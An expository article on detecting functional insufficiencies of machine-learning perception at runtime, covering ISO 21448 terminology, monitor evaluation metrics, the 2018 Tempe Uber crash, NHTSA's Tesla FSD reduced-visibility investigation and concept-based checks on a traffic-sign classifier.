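# Detecting functional insufficiencies of machine-learning perception at runtime with interpretable intermediate representations

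## What a functional insufficiency is and what a runtime monitor can observe

A functional insufficiency is a shortfall in a system's specification or performance that can lead to hazardous behaviour even when every part of the system works as built. The term comes from road-vehicle safety and applies above all to perception, the part of an automated vehicle that turns camera, radar or laser data into a description of the surroundings, such as where pedestrians and stop signs are. Deep neural networks now do much of this work. Their behaviour comes from parameters fitted to labelled example images rather than from hand-written rules for what a pedestrian looks like. Such a network can fail to detect a pedestrian even when the hardware is intact and the software has no programming errors.

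Testing before release finds some of these shortfalls. For the rest, engineers can add a runtime monitor, a component that runs alongside the network during operation and raises an alarm when the network's output is unreliable. The vehicle can then slow down, switch to another sensor or hand control to a driver. Many monitors use numbers that people cannot interpret. Others use values between the image and the final output that stand for recognizable things, such as "wheel", "arm" or "triangular sign", which can help an engineer understand why an alarm went off.

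### The definition in ISO 21448

ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), the standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" of road vehicles, defines two kinds of functional insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a specification, possibly incomplete, that contributes to hazardous behaviour when some circumstance activates it. One of the standard's examples is a specification that omits an uncommon road sign, so the system cannot handle it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability that has the same effect, such as a sensor's short range. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls the two kinds incomplete requirements and technical limitations. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023), an error model for driving automation, gives a perception example of a performance insufficiency, in which an object detector (a model that finds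 and labels objects in an image) finds too few of the obstacles.

Neither kind is a fault in the usual sense. Faults are covered by an older series of standards, ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions such as a flipped bit in memory or a programming mistake that makes the software depart from its specification. That series rests on the assumption that a function is safe as long as it works as intended, and ISO 21448 covers the cases where this assumption fails. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be read as a systematic fault, but it prescribes separate measures. The difference matters in practice. Two processors that run the same network on the same image will expose a flipped bit because their results disagree, but if the network never learned a certain sign, both will return the same wrong answer.

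*On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) points out that the definitions are circular: hazardous behaviour is what functional insufficiencies cause, and a functional insufficiency is something that contributes to hazardous behaviour. In practice, a weakness counts as a functional insufficiency only after someone has established that it can make a vehicle behave dangerously. Until then, ISO calls it a "potential" functional insufficiency. Most weaknesses that researchers find on image benchmarks, which involve no vehicle, are only potential insufficiencies.

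### From a new road sign to a missed stop

In ISO's terminology, a triggering condition is a specific circumstance in a driving scenario that activates a functional insufficiency in one component. That component then delivers a wrong or missing output, called an output insufficiency. The output insufficiency, alone or together with those of other components, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the whole vehicle. Harm follows if somebody is in the way and nobody regains control in time.

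Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, illustrate the chain with a stop sign whose design is missing from the training data. The lack of similar signs in training, which they call a safety concern, is the source of the functional insufficiency, the network's inability to generalise to such signs. The triggering condition is the sign's appearance in front of the camera. The network then does not recognise the sign correctly, which is the output insufficiency. As a result, the system does not register that it has to stop, and the vehicle drives on.

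If the network instead mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders a stop, every link up to the output insufficiency stays the same, but the vehicle stops and no hazardous behaviour occurs. A monitor that raises an alarm here would detect a real error but prevent no hazard. Errors and hazards therefore need separate counts, since a monitor can detect many errors with little effect on the number of hazards.

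A detector can also report objects that are not there. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (2024) lists both missed objects (false negatives) and ghost objects (false positives) among the output insufficiencies. ISO's example is a false positive, in which an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on the highway.

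### Where the insufficiencies come from

Abrecht and colleagues, all at the supplier Bosch, collect fourteen safety concerns and sort them into four groups by origin. Their scheme has influenced ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on the safety of AI in road vehicles.

- The open world changes and has no complete description. Electric scooters arrived on the streets after many data sets were finished, and a network trained on those sets will generally label a rider as a pedestrian.
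- Data and their preparation can mislead. If the training images come from one type of camera and the vehicle carries another, the network works on pictures that differ systematically from those it learned from.
- Deep networks have awkward characteristics of their own. One is brittleness: when experimenters pasted a guitar over a photograph of a monkey, a network reported a person.
- Analysis and evaluation can hide a weakness. An average error rate gives a distant car the same weight as a near one, although the near one usually matters more for safety.

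The first and last groups concern any component of an automated vehicle, the middle two only deep learning.

Different causes can produce the same output. A network may miss a stop sign because the sign's design is new to it, or because someone has placed an adversarial patch (a pattern made to mislead networks) in the scene. These causes need different remedies, and an engineer cannot tell from an alarm alone which one to use.

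Even ISO's two kinds of insufficiency are hard to distinguish in learned components. Deep learning is appealing because nobody has to write down what every stop sign looks like; the training data replace the explicit description. It is therefore unclear whether the requirements omitted the new sign or the network lacked the ability to recognize it. The distinction matters for repairing the system, but the monitor has to handle the same wrong output in either case.

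### What a monitor has to work with

Checking a network during development is simple because a program can compare its outputs with labels that people have given the test images. In operation, there are no labels. A conventional safety monitor can often use a measurement instead. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), gives the example of a factory robot whose monitor compares the braking distance with the distance a laser measures to the nearest obstacle. No equally simple measurement can determine whether a patch of pixels is a pedestrian. If another component could give the right answer in time, the vehicle would do better to use that component instead of the network.

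Writing rules for the network's internal values is also difficult. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (2026) still describes formal specifications over learned representations as an open challenge.

*Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)* (Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan, 2023) lists four ways a detector's output can be wrong: a missed object, a ghost object, a wrong class or a wrong size. A monitor can't observe any of these errors directly without the true answer, so it has to infer them from five other signals.

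- Inputs. A monitor can measure brightness or noise in the image, or train a second network to reconstruct normal images and raise an alarm when the reconstruction comes out badly. This catches fog, glare and water drops better than it catches an unusual object in a clear picture.
- Internal activations. These are the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute on the way to an output. A monitor can compare them with the values that occurred during training. They carry information about this particular network, but researchers have no settled rule for which layer to read.
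- Outputs. A monitor can check whether a reported object has a plausible size and position, or whether the network's confidence is high enough.
- Other sensors. Laser points can confirm that something solid stands where the camera network reports a car. A second camera can expose objects that a detector missed in the first. For purely semantic questions, such as what a sign means, simple sensors are of little help.
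- Earlier frames. A pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears within a few video frames points to an error in at least one of them.

A classifier's confidence scores call for particular caution. Classifiers usually end in a softmax step, which rescales the raw scores so that they sum to one and look like probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to read handwritten digits, then gave one of them 10,000 pictures of clothing. For around 4,000 of these, the network returned a digit with a softmax score above 0.95.

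Comparison over time delays the alarm. At ten frames per second, a monitor that waits five frames before raising an alarm takes half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres. A check that runs on each reported object also cannot flag an object the detector missed, because there is no report to check.

In their survey, *Runtime Safety Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks for Perception*, Schotschneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2025) conclude that no single monitor covers all the risks. Ferreira and colleagues find the published experiments too contradictory to rank the methods. In an earlier benchmark by some of the same researchers, several methods performed poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them.

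### Unfamiliar input and wrong output

Much of the research on monitors has addressed the related question of whether an input resembles the training data. Researchers call inputs that don't resemble it "out-of-distribution". The rationale is that networks do well on familiar data and badly on other data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that unfamiliar input and wrong output are different things, and they measure the difference.

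For an image x, let f(x) be the network's output and Ω(x) the correct answer. The scope of the network is the set of images for which f(x) = Ω(x). A perfect monitor would raise an alarm on exactly the images outside this set. A second network trained on the same data will have a different scope, whereas the training distribution depends only on the data. A network can therefore be right about an image unlike its training data, or wrong about one that resembles the images it was trained on.

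Their illustration uses CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes. The network's accuracy is 93.7% on the original images and drops to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. There is no principled way to decide at which factor the images leave the training distribution. A monitor that rejected everything at factor 2 would discard about four correct outputs for each wrong one, and it would still let through the wrong outputs for 6.3% of the original images.

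They then simulated a perfect out-of-distribution monitor, which is possible in a test because the source of each image is known. They ran it on 27 mixtures of familiar and unfamiliar images, with two network architectures. The mixtures most favourable to the monitor contained objects of entirely new classes, which the network cannot classify correctly. In the median experiment on these mixtures, the monitor still missed more than 7% of the network's errors. It missed a larger share in mixtures with brightened, blurred or maliciously altered images. These figures depend on the proportion of unfamiliar images in the mixture. Where new kinds of object are rare, familiar images account for more of the errors, and the same monitor would catch a smaller share of them.

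*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses the criterion that follows from this, that a good monitor rejects wrong predictions and accepts right ones, regardless of how the input relates to the training data. An input's origin can still matter for diagnosis. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) distinguish three boundaries: the operating conditions engineers designed the system for, the training distribution, and the scope of the model. The new stop sign is within the operating conditions but outside the training distribution. It may be inside or outside the model's scope, since networks recognize some unfamiliar signs correctly.

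### Concepts, probes and bottlenecks

In this field, a concept is a human-named property or part that a model scores in an image, such as "leg", "red border" or "triangular". A set of these scores between the image and the final output forms an interpretable intermediate representation. *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (2023), a survey, separates the two main ways to obtain one by whether the concepts are introduced after training or built into the network's design.

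A concept bottleneck model has interpretable intermediate representations by design. Its first part, g, maps the image x to a list of concept scores, and its second part, h, maps those scores to the class, so the prediction is h(g(x)). In the medical example of *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), g scores features such as bone spurs in an image, and h turns the scores into a grade of arthritis. A traffic-sign version might score "triangular", "red border" and "black exclamation mark" and derive "general danger" from them. Although h receives only the concept scores, task errors in the 2020 experiments were comparable to those of ordinary networks. However, training requires images labeled with the concepts.

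One can train h on the true concept labels, train it on the scores that a finished g produces, or train g and h together. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), training h on the true labels keeps the scores closest to their human meaning but tends to perform worse, because h learns from clean labels and then receives noisy predictions from g. Joint training lets the concepts drift towards whatever helps the final prediction.

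A concept probe can be added to a trained network without changing it. An engineer collects images with and without a concept, records the network's internal activations on each, and trains a small model to tell the two groups apart. If a is the list of activations for an image, a simple probe computes a weighted sum w·a + b and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. At runtime, a probe for the concept "leg" uses activations the network already computes to predict whether a leg is present.

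Probes and bottleneck models allow different checks. The network doesn't use a probe's output to compute its answer, so a conflict between the two ("pedestrian", but no leg, arm or head) is evidence that something is wrong, while agreement is only weak evidence that the answer is right. A bottleneck model computes the class from the concepts, so comparing the two would add almost no information. Its monitor has to check whether the concepts are consistent with each other, or compare them with an external rule or a second model. Neither design can detect a coherent error, which is a wrong output whose concepts all fit together. Both also assume that a score named "red border" responds to red borders, which has to be tested separately.

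### Scoring a monitor

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) identifies four separate research fields that work on detecting classifier failures, each with its own metrics and baselines. Readers need only a few quantities to understand most of the results.

Suppose a traffic-sign classifier labels 1,000 images and gets 50 of them wrong. The base rate, the share of inputs on which the monitored model is wrong, is 5%. A monitor raises 120 alarms, 40 on wrong labels and 80 on correct ones. Monitor recall, the share of errors that set off an alarm, is 40 of 50, or 80%. Monitor precision, the share of alarms that point to a real error, is 40 of 120, or 33%. For an object detector, these measures first require a definition of an error. Dario and colleagues treat a whole image as wrong if it contains at least one missed or ghost object. This strict rule raises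 the base rate in crowded scenes.

Many monitors compute a graded suspicion score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more errors but also rejects more correct outputs. The monitor in the example rejects 80 of 950 correct outputs, or 8.4%. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the share of correct outputs rejected, for every possible threshold. The area under the curve (AUROC) equals the probability that a randomly chosen error gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct output, with ties counting half. Perfect ordering gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. If the monitor in the example outputs only yes or no, its AUROC is (1 + 0.80 − 0.084) / 2, or about 0.86.

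AUROC does not depend on the base rate, and precision depends on it heavily. With recall r, base rate b and a share q of correct outputs rejected,

precision = r·b / (r·b + q·(1 − b)).

If the classifier improves until it errs on 5 images in 1,000 and r and q stay the same, precision falls from 33% to below 5% (about 4 useful alarms among 88), while the AUROC stays at 0.86.

Any such figure needs a comparison with the crudest monitor of all, the one that always raises an alarm.

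| | Example monitor | Always alarms | Never alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor recall | 80% | 100% | 0% |
| Monitor precision | 33% | 5% | undefined |
| Correct outputs rejected | 8.4% | 100% | 0% |
| Right decisions overall | 91% | 5% | 95% |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The constant alarm, which fires on every image, has perfect recall, so high recall alone does not show that a monitor is useful. Its precision equals the base rate, as does the average precision of a monitor that fires at random. A useful monitor must have a precision above the base rate, so 60% is a poor result if the model is wrong on 55% of the test images. The popular F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, can also mislead if the base rate is ignored, because the constant alarm gets 0.10 at a base rate of 5% and 0.67 at a base rate of 50%. The share of correct decisions misleads in the other direction,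 since it is highest in the table for the monitor that never raises an alarm.

A constant alarm would keep a vehicle from driving, so *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) rules out "always brake and stop" as a trivial solution. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) describes the trade-off between safety and service with three quantities: the safety gain from the monitor, the residual hazard, and the availability cost, which is the service lost because of the monitor. If each uncaught error counts as one unit of hazard and each needless alarm as one unit of lost service, the example monitor has a safety gain of 0.04 per image, a residual hazard of 0.01 and an availability cost of 0.08. The constant alarm has a safety gain of 0.05, a residual hazard of 0 and an availability cost of 0.95.

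The equal weights are an assumption, and Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues want evaluators to state it openly because some errors have worse consequences than others. They give the example of a missed pedestrian on the sidewalk. The monitor is better than no monitor if a missed error is weighted more than twice as heavily as a needless alarm, and better than a constant alarm if it is weighted less than 87 times as heavily.

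## Two road cases: the 2018 Tempe crash and Tesla software in reduced visibility

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car, a Volvo XC90, with an experimental driving system. The car approached at about 45 mph (72 km/h) and hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). An operator sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency, but she spent most of the six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show.

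The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the Tempe crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's poor safety management as a contributing factor. The driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. Its software followed its design up to the impact, which makes the crash a well-documented case of functional insufficiency.

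### How the label and the predicted path changed

The car carried radars, cameras and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances. The software combined their data and put each object into one of four classes: vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its earlier positions (the tracking history) and from a goal typical of its class. For a vehicle in a traffic lane, for instance, the goal was to follow that lane. Objects in the class "other" had no goal, and the software assumed they would stay where they were. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

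The recorded data show what these rules did with the pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as are all later classes) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating several times | Stationary or along the left lane |
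| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

The radar first detected the pedestrian at a distance of about 107 metres, but the software never labelled her as a pedestrian. Each time the software changed her label, it discarded her movement history, so it usually predicted next that she would stay still. When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the software predicted that she would travel along the neighbouring lane like a car or a cyclist, although she was walking across it. At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her on the right, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible.

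Even the correct label might not have been enough for the software to predict the crossing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical supplement on the driving system, the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It could still project a crossing from a pedestrian's measured speed, but only while the label "pedestrian" persisted.

### Insufficiencies of specification and of performance

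The sorting of the NTSB's findings into ISO 21448's two kinds of insufficiency is an interpretation. The NTSB did not sort them this way, and its report came out three years before the standard.

The missing goal is the clearest insufficiency of specification. Uber trained its operators to expect people crossing in the middle of a block, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered them, yet the software was not designed to account for them. The software also dropped an object's tracking history each time its class changed, and it treated every "other" object as stationary. These are insufficiencies of specification too, because the software was following its design rules.

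The wrong and unstable labels are better described as a performance insufficiency. The design included a pedestrian class, and the software could generally recognise pedestrians but failed to recognise this one. The distinction is not entirely clear. In one passage of its report, the NTSB attributes even the missing label to the absence of a crosswalk, while in its analysis it treats recognition as hard for any automated driving system.

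The two kinds of insufficiency made each other worse because the software discarded an object's tracking history when its label changed. After the crash, Uber changed the specification so that the software kept this history and could assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing mid-block. Uber then ran the sensor data from the crash through a version from September 2018, which labelled the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and would have started braking more than 4 seconds before it. This was the company's own simulation of one crash that its engineers already knew, and the new version contained other changes, so the result does not show how much either repair contributed.

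### Which readable value could have raised an alarm

Any answer to this question relies on hindsight. Nobody ran the monitors described here, and it is easy to pick a rule that would have detected a crash when the record covers every tenth of a second.

The system did have values that a person can read: a class name, a position and a predicted path. One possible monitor counts how often the class of a single object changes. The lidar-based class first changed 4.2 seconds before impact and changed again at about 3.8 seconds, so a monitor that tolerated one change would have raised an alarm at the second. Another possible monitor compares the predicted path with the positions that follow. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second moves more than a metre in a second, which contradicts the prediction "stationary". Lidar positions were available from 5.2 seconds before impact, so this check could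 have raised an alarm at around 4.2 seconds. Either monitor would have had to link successive detections itself, because the software treated the pedestrian as a new object after each change of class.

The position check can catch an error that counting labels misses. From 2.5 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the system kept classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle and predicted that she would follow the lane, as one would expect of a bicycle. The class and path were consistent with each other, but both were wrong. A monitor that started counting labels only in this interval would have detected no problem, but her measured positions still contradicted the predicted path.

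A monitor that looks for parts such as "leg" or "wheel" in the camera image would have had less time. In the forward-camera recordings, the pedestrian becomes visible only about two seconds before impact, first her shoes and then the bicycle's rims. Investigators who visited the site at night found visibility considerably better than in the dash-camera video, so a better camera might have allowed an earlier alarm.

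The larger unknown is how often these monitors would have raised needless alarms. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. If ordinary bushes, signs and parked cars had triggered a needless alarm on one trip in a hundred, there would have been 500 needless alarms on the route for one useful one. The NTSB report doesn't include a count of how often the labels of harmless objects changed, so the precision of such a monitor can't be estimated.

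### Tesla's monitor for degraded camera images

In the second case, the cars already had a runtime monitor. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is camera-only driver-assistance software that steers and brakes while the driver watches the road. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a "degradation detection system" meant to detect when conditions such as glare, fog or dust impair the cameras and to warn the driver.

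The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation on 17 October 2024 after reports of four crashes in reduced visibility. In one of them, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian, according to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*. On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to an estimated 3,203,754. According to the opening document from NHTSA (2026), the alleged defect is that the monitor itself fails to detect the degraded state in reduced visibility and warn the driver appropriately. An engineering analysis often precedes a recall, but it is not a finding that a defect exists. In October 2026 Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) still described the investigation as current.

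NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first stage, is the fullest official account. It reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes, and in each, FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. In ISO's terms, the glare or fog is the triggering condition, and the failure to detect or track the vehicle is the output insufficiency. The monitor that should have reduced the harm failed under the same conditions.

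Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. When NHTSA closed the first stage, it did not know when the update had gone out or which vehicles had it. Tesla has also announced a "direct photon-counting" technique that, it says, eliminates the degradation caused by glare.

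Tesla's general position is that drivers must stay attentive and intervene when necessary, according to FOX 29's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* (2026), which cites Reuters. The company has also published favourable figures, though not in reply to NHTSA. ecomento's *Tesla veröffentlicht FSD-Sicherheitsdaten für Europa* (2026) reports that Tesla gives a success rate of 98% for more than 230,000 scenario tests in several countries, and says the rate stays above 98% in rain and fog. These figures describe how the car drove, but not how often the monitor detected that the cameras were impaired.

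It is also impossible to calculate the monitor's recall from the nine crashes, because when a warning works, the driver takes over and there is usually no crash to report. Tesla also told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly, which NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA does not say which quantities the monitor computes from the images, so it is unclear whether an engineer could use them to identify glare or fog as the reason for an alarm.

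### Signal, time and response

A monitor needs different signals in the two cases. In Tempe, the pedestrian was in the data for 5.6 seconds under the wrong labels, so a monitor that checks each tracked object would have had data to check. For a vehicle that FSD never detects, a monitor needs a measure of the whole image, or a second sensor that glare does not affect in the same way. It must also treat "no vehicle ahead" as unreliable while the image is poor, because an empty road and a camera blinded by glare can produce the same output.

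How early the alarm must come depends on how the system responds to it. Uber limited automatic braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s² and its increase to 5 m/s² each second. The stopping distance under these limits, calculated from the recorded speeds, is about 42 metres, so the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact to stop in time. An alarm 3.8 seconds before impact would have left 1.6 seconds to confirm the danger. An alarm based on the camera images would have come two seconds or less before impact, too late for a full stop.

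The car may not have needed to stop completely, because slowing down would have given the pedestrian time to walk clear. The Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking relies on the same effect. Volvo simulated this system with 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking began 1.4 seconds before impact, avoided the collision in 17 variations, and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The system was off on the night of the crash. Uber had disabled it during automated driving because the car's two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes had no rule for handling conflicting commands.

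An alarm meant to warn a person has to come earlier still. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped the car by braking fully about two seconds before impact. An alarm 3.8 seconds before impact would have given a distracted operator less than two seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. *Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* likewise objects to designs that hand control to a human because the driver may not have enough time to take over. NHTSA's concern about late alerts in FSD is also about how much time drivers have to react.

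The Tempe software recognised the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause, called action suppression, in which the system held back braking while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. The operator got no alert when the pause began. When it ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the system could no longer avoid the collision within its braking limits, and its design did not allow hard braking just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown instead.

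By the same arithmetic, removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only from 63 to about 56 km/h, because deceleration built up so slowly under Uber's limits. Uber later allowed it to build up four times as fast, which would have brought the impact speed below 40 km/h.

Uber had introduced the pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. A monitor's precision therefore affects safety as well as passenger comfort, because engineers who expect many false alarms will restrict what an alarm can do. After the crash, Uber removed the pause and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, though by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph (40 km/h) on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh.

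## A traffic-sign classifier that names colours, shapes and symbols

Researchers can count how many errors a monitor catches on labelled test images, which they cannot do with the crash records from Tempe and Tesla. Several groups have tried concept-based checks on the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of photographs of 43 kinds of road sign, with 39,209 images for training and 12,630 for testing. Road signs suit these checks because they combine a small set of colours, shapes and symbols, so a person can write down what each sign must contain.

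Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2024), in *Applying Concept-Based Models for Enhanced Safety Argumentation*, trained a concept bottleneck model on this benchmark. It was intended for a highway construction-zone assistant that asks the driver to take over when the classifier recognises a roadwork sign, so they most want to avoid missing such signs. The paper focuses on the safety argument for this kind of system and covers runtime checks only briefly.

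### From the image to 43 zeros and ones

The model scores 43 concepts in five groups: main colour, border colour, shape, number and symbol. (There are also 43 kinds of sign, but this is a coincidence.) Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, had annotated the benchmark in a similar way. Their 43 concepts are four main colours, two border colours, four shapes, eight digits (no sign in the set shows a 4 or a 9) and 25 symbols.

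The researchers assigned concepts to each kind of sign rather than to each image. Every photograph of a roadwork sign is therefore labelled "white", "red border", "triangular" and "construction site", even if shadow hides the symbol completely. This means a "wrong concept" in the results can be a feature that a person couldn't have made out in the picture either.

The first part of the model, a large image network called EfficientNet V2, gives each concept a score between 0 and 1. The program then converts each score to 0 or 1, using a threshold of 0.5. The second part, a small network with two hidden layers of 64 units, computes the label from these 43 values alone. Costa de Araujo and colleagues trained the first part alone and then trained the second on its outputs. They used the threshold because graded scores can carry information about the label that is unrelated to the named concept,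 an effect known as leakage.

### What the bottleneck costs

The researchers trained the bottleneck model 50 times with different random starting values, and did the same with a plain network built like the first part of the model. Mean accuracy was 97.34% for the bottleneck model and 99.06% for the plain network, which is about 336 errors against 119 on the 12,630 test images. The bottleneck model's recall on roadwork signs was also about two percentage points lower on average, though its best run missed only one of these signs.

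Given these numbers, any monitor that depends on the bottleneck must catch about 65% of the bottleneck model's errors to leave no more uncaught errors than the plain network has without a monitor.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute part of the loss to the 0.5 threshold and expect better tuning to recover some of it. A related experiment partly supports the threshold explanation. In *Towards Engineered Safe AI with Modular Concept Models*, Heidemann, Kurzidem and colleagues (2024) trained a separate network for each concept, then chose the sign whose concept pattern was nearest to the scores. Accuracy was 97.66% with graded scores and 96.01% with zeros and ones. Graded scores brought no gain when a decision tree replaced the nearest-pattern rule.

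For one trained bottleneck model, with an accuracy of 97.7%, Costa de Araujo and colleagues counted how often labels and concepts were right together:

| | All 43 concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Label right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Label wrong | 0 | 285 |

Every wrong label began with a wrong concept. When all the concepts are right, the second network receives the same 43 values for every sign of the same kind, such as roadwork. It therefore only had to learn one pattern per kind of sign, and it learned them all.

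In the 57 cases in the top right, the model chose the correct label despite a concept error. In one, it wrongly detected a red border on a sign that ends an 80 km/h limit, perhaps because the background was dark. The researchers find such cases worrying because the concepts no longer properly explain the label.

A monitor that could check each concept against its true value would have a recall of 100% on this test and a precision of 83% (285 of 342). In operation, though, the monitor does not have the true values.

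### Hamming distance

When the true values are available, the simplest comparison is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two lists of zeros and ones differ. For a predicted list c and a true list t it is

h(c, t) = |c₁ − t₁| + |c₂ − t₂| + … + |c₄₃ − t₄₃|.

A distance of 0 means all concepts are right. One missing symbol gives a distance of 1. Mistaking a triangular sign for a round one gives 2, because "triangular" is missing and "round" has been added.

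The distance can be calculated only for annotated images, because it requires t, so it can help an engineer sort errors after a test but cannot trigger an alarm on the road. Costa de Araujo and colleagues propose it as a safety-relevant measure of how severe an error is, but their own examples give reason to doubt this. Missing a roadwork sign is the most serious kind of error for a construction-zone assistant, yet the best model's one such error has a distance of 1, the smallest an error can have. The largest distance they show is 7, for a badly degraded photograph of an ice warning. The distance measures how far off the concept scores are, whereas the danger depends on what the vehicle does with the label.

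### Five rules and three wrong labels

The researchers propose five rules for use at runtime that don't require ground truth. The rules limit how many concepts from each group may be present at once. The paper describes three wrong labels in detail, and the table shows how the rules apply to each.

| | Roadwork read as yield | Ice warning read as keep right | Priority road read as no entry |
|---|---|---|---|
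| Predicted concepts | white, red border, triangular | blue, round, arrow to bottom right | none |
| Exactly one main colour | kept | kept | broken |
| Exactly one shape | kept | kept | broken |
| At most one border colour | kept | kept | kept |
| At most three numbers | kept | kept | kept |
| At most three symbols | kept | kept | kept |
| Hamming distance to the truth | 1 | 7 | 3 |

Only the third error breaks a rule. Shadow and an obstruction hid part of the priority road sign, and the model found no concepts in it. The second network still had to output one of the 43 labels, and it output "no entry". The rules work well here because no sign matches an empty list of concepts.

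The rules are very loose, though. They would allow, for example, a blue octagon with a bicycle and the digits 3, 7 and 8. With the group sizes in the 2023 annotation, they permit about 11.7 million patterns (4 main colours × 4 shapes × 3 border options × 93 sets of digits × 2,626 sets of symbols), of which 43 belong to real signs.

Costa de Araujo and colleagues don't report how many of the 285 wrong labels break at least one rule, or how many of the 12,345 right labels do, so the monitor's recall and precision are unknown. The researchers picked the three examples to illustrate different points, so the examples can't be used to estimate either figure. Costa de Araujo, Balu and colleagues (2025) later summarised the study in a two-page abstract under the same title.

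### Errors that match another real sign

An obvious improvement is to permit only the 43 patterns of real signs and raise an alarm at anything else. Brunner, Diehl and colleagues had already tried this on the same benchmark in *Leveraging Semantic Embeddings for Safety-Critical Applications* (2019). In their example, a classifier labelled an "end of no overtaking" sign as "no overtaking", while the concepts were "round, red, crossed out, cars, no number". No real sign is both red and crossed out, so the check raised an alarm. The concepts also pointed to a likely cause of the error. The lens had left red fringes in the photograph, and such fringes were rare in the training images.

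The stricter check would still pass the first two errors in the table. A roadwork sign without its construction symbol has the concepts "white, red border, triangular", which is exactly the pattern of a yield sign. The misread ice warning, with the concepts "blue, round, arrow to bottom right", also appears to match the complete pattern of "keep right". This assumes that the blue signs have no border concept, as suggested by the annotation by Heidemann and colleagues, where the white border goes with the yellow, square priority road sign.

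No check that uses only the 43 concept values can distinguish the misread roadwork sign from a correctly read yield sign, because both produce the same values. The check must either accept both or raise an alarm at every correctly read yield sign. Adding the label to the check doesn't help, because a bottleneck model computes the label from the same values. The misread roadwork sign is a coherent error, meaning that its concepts are wrong but together correctly describe another sign.

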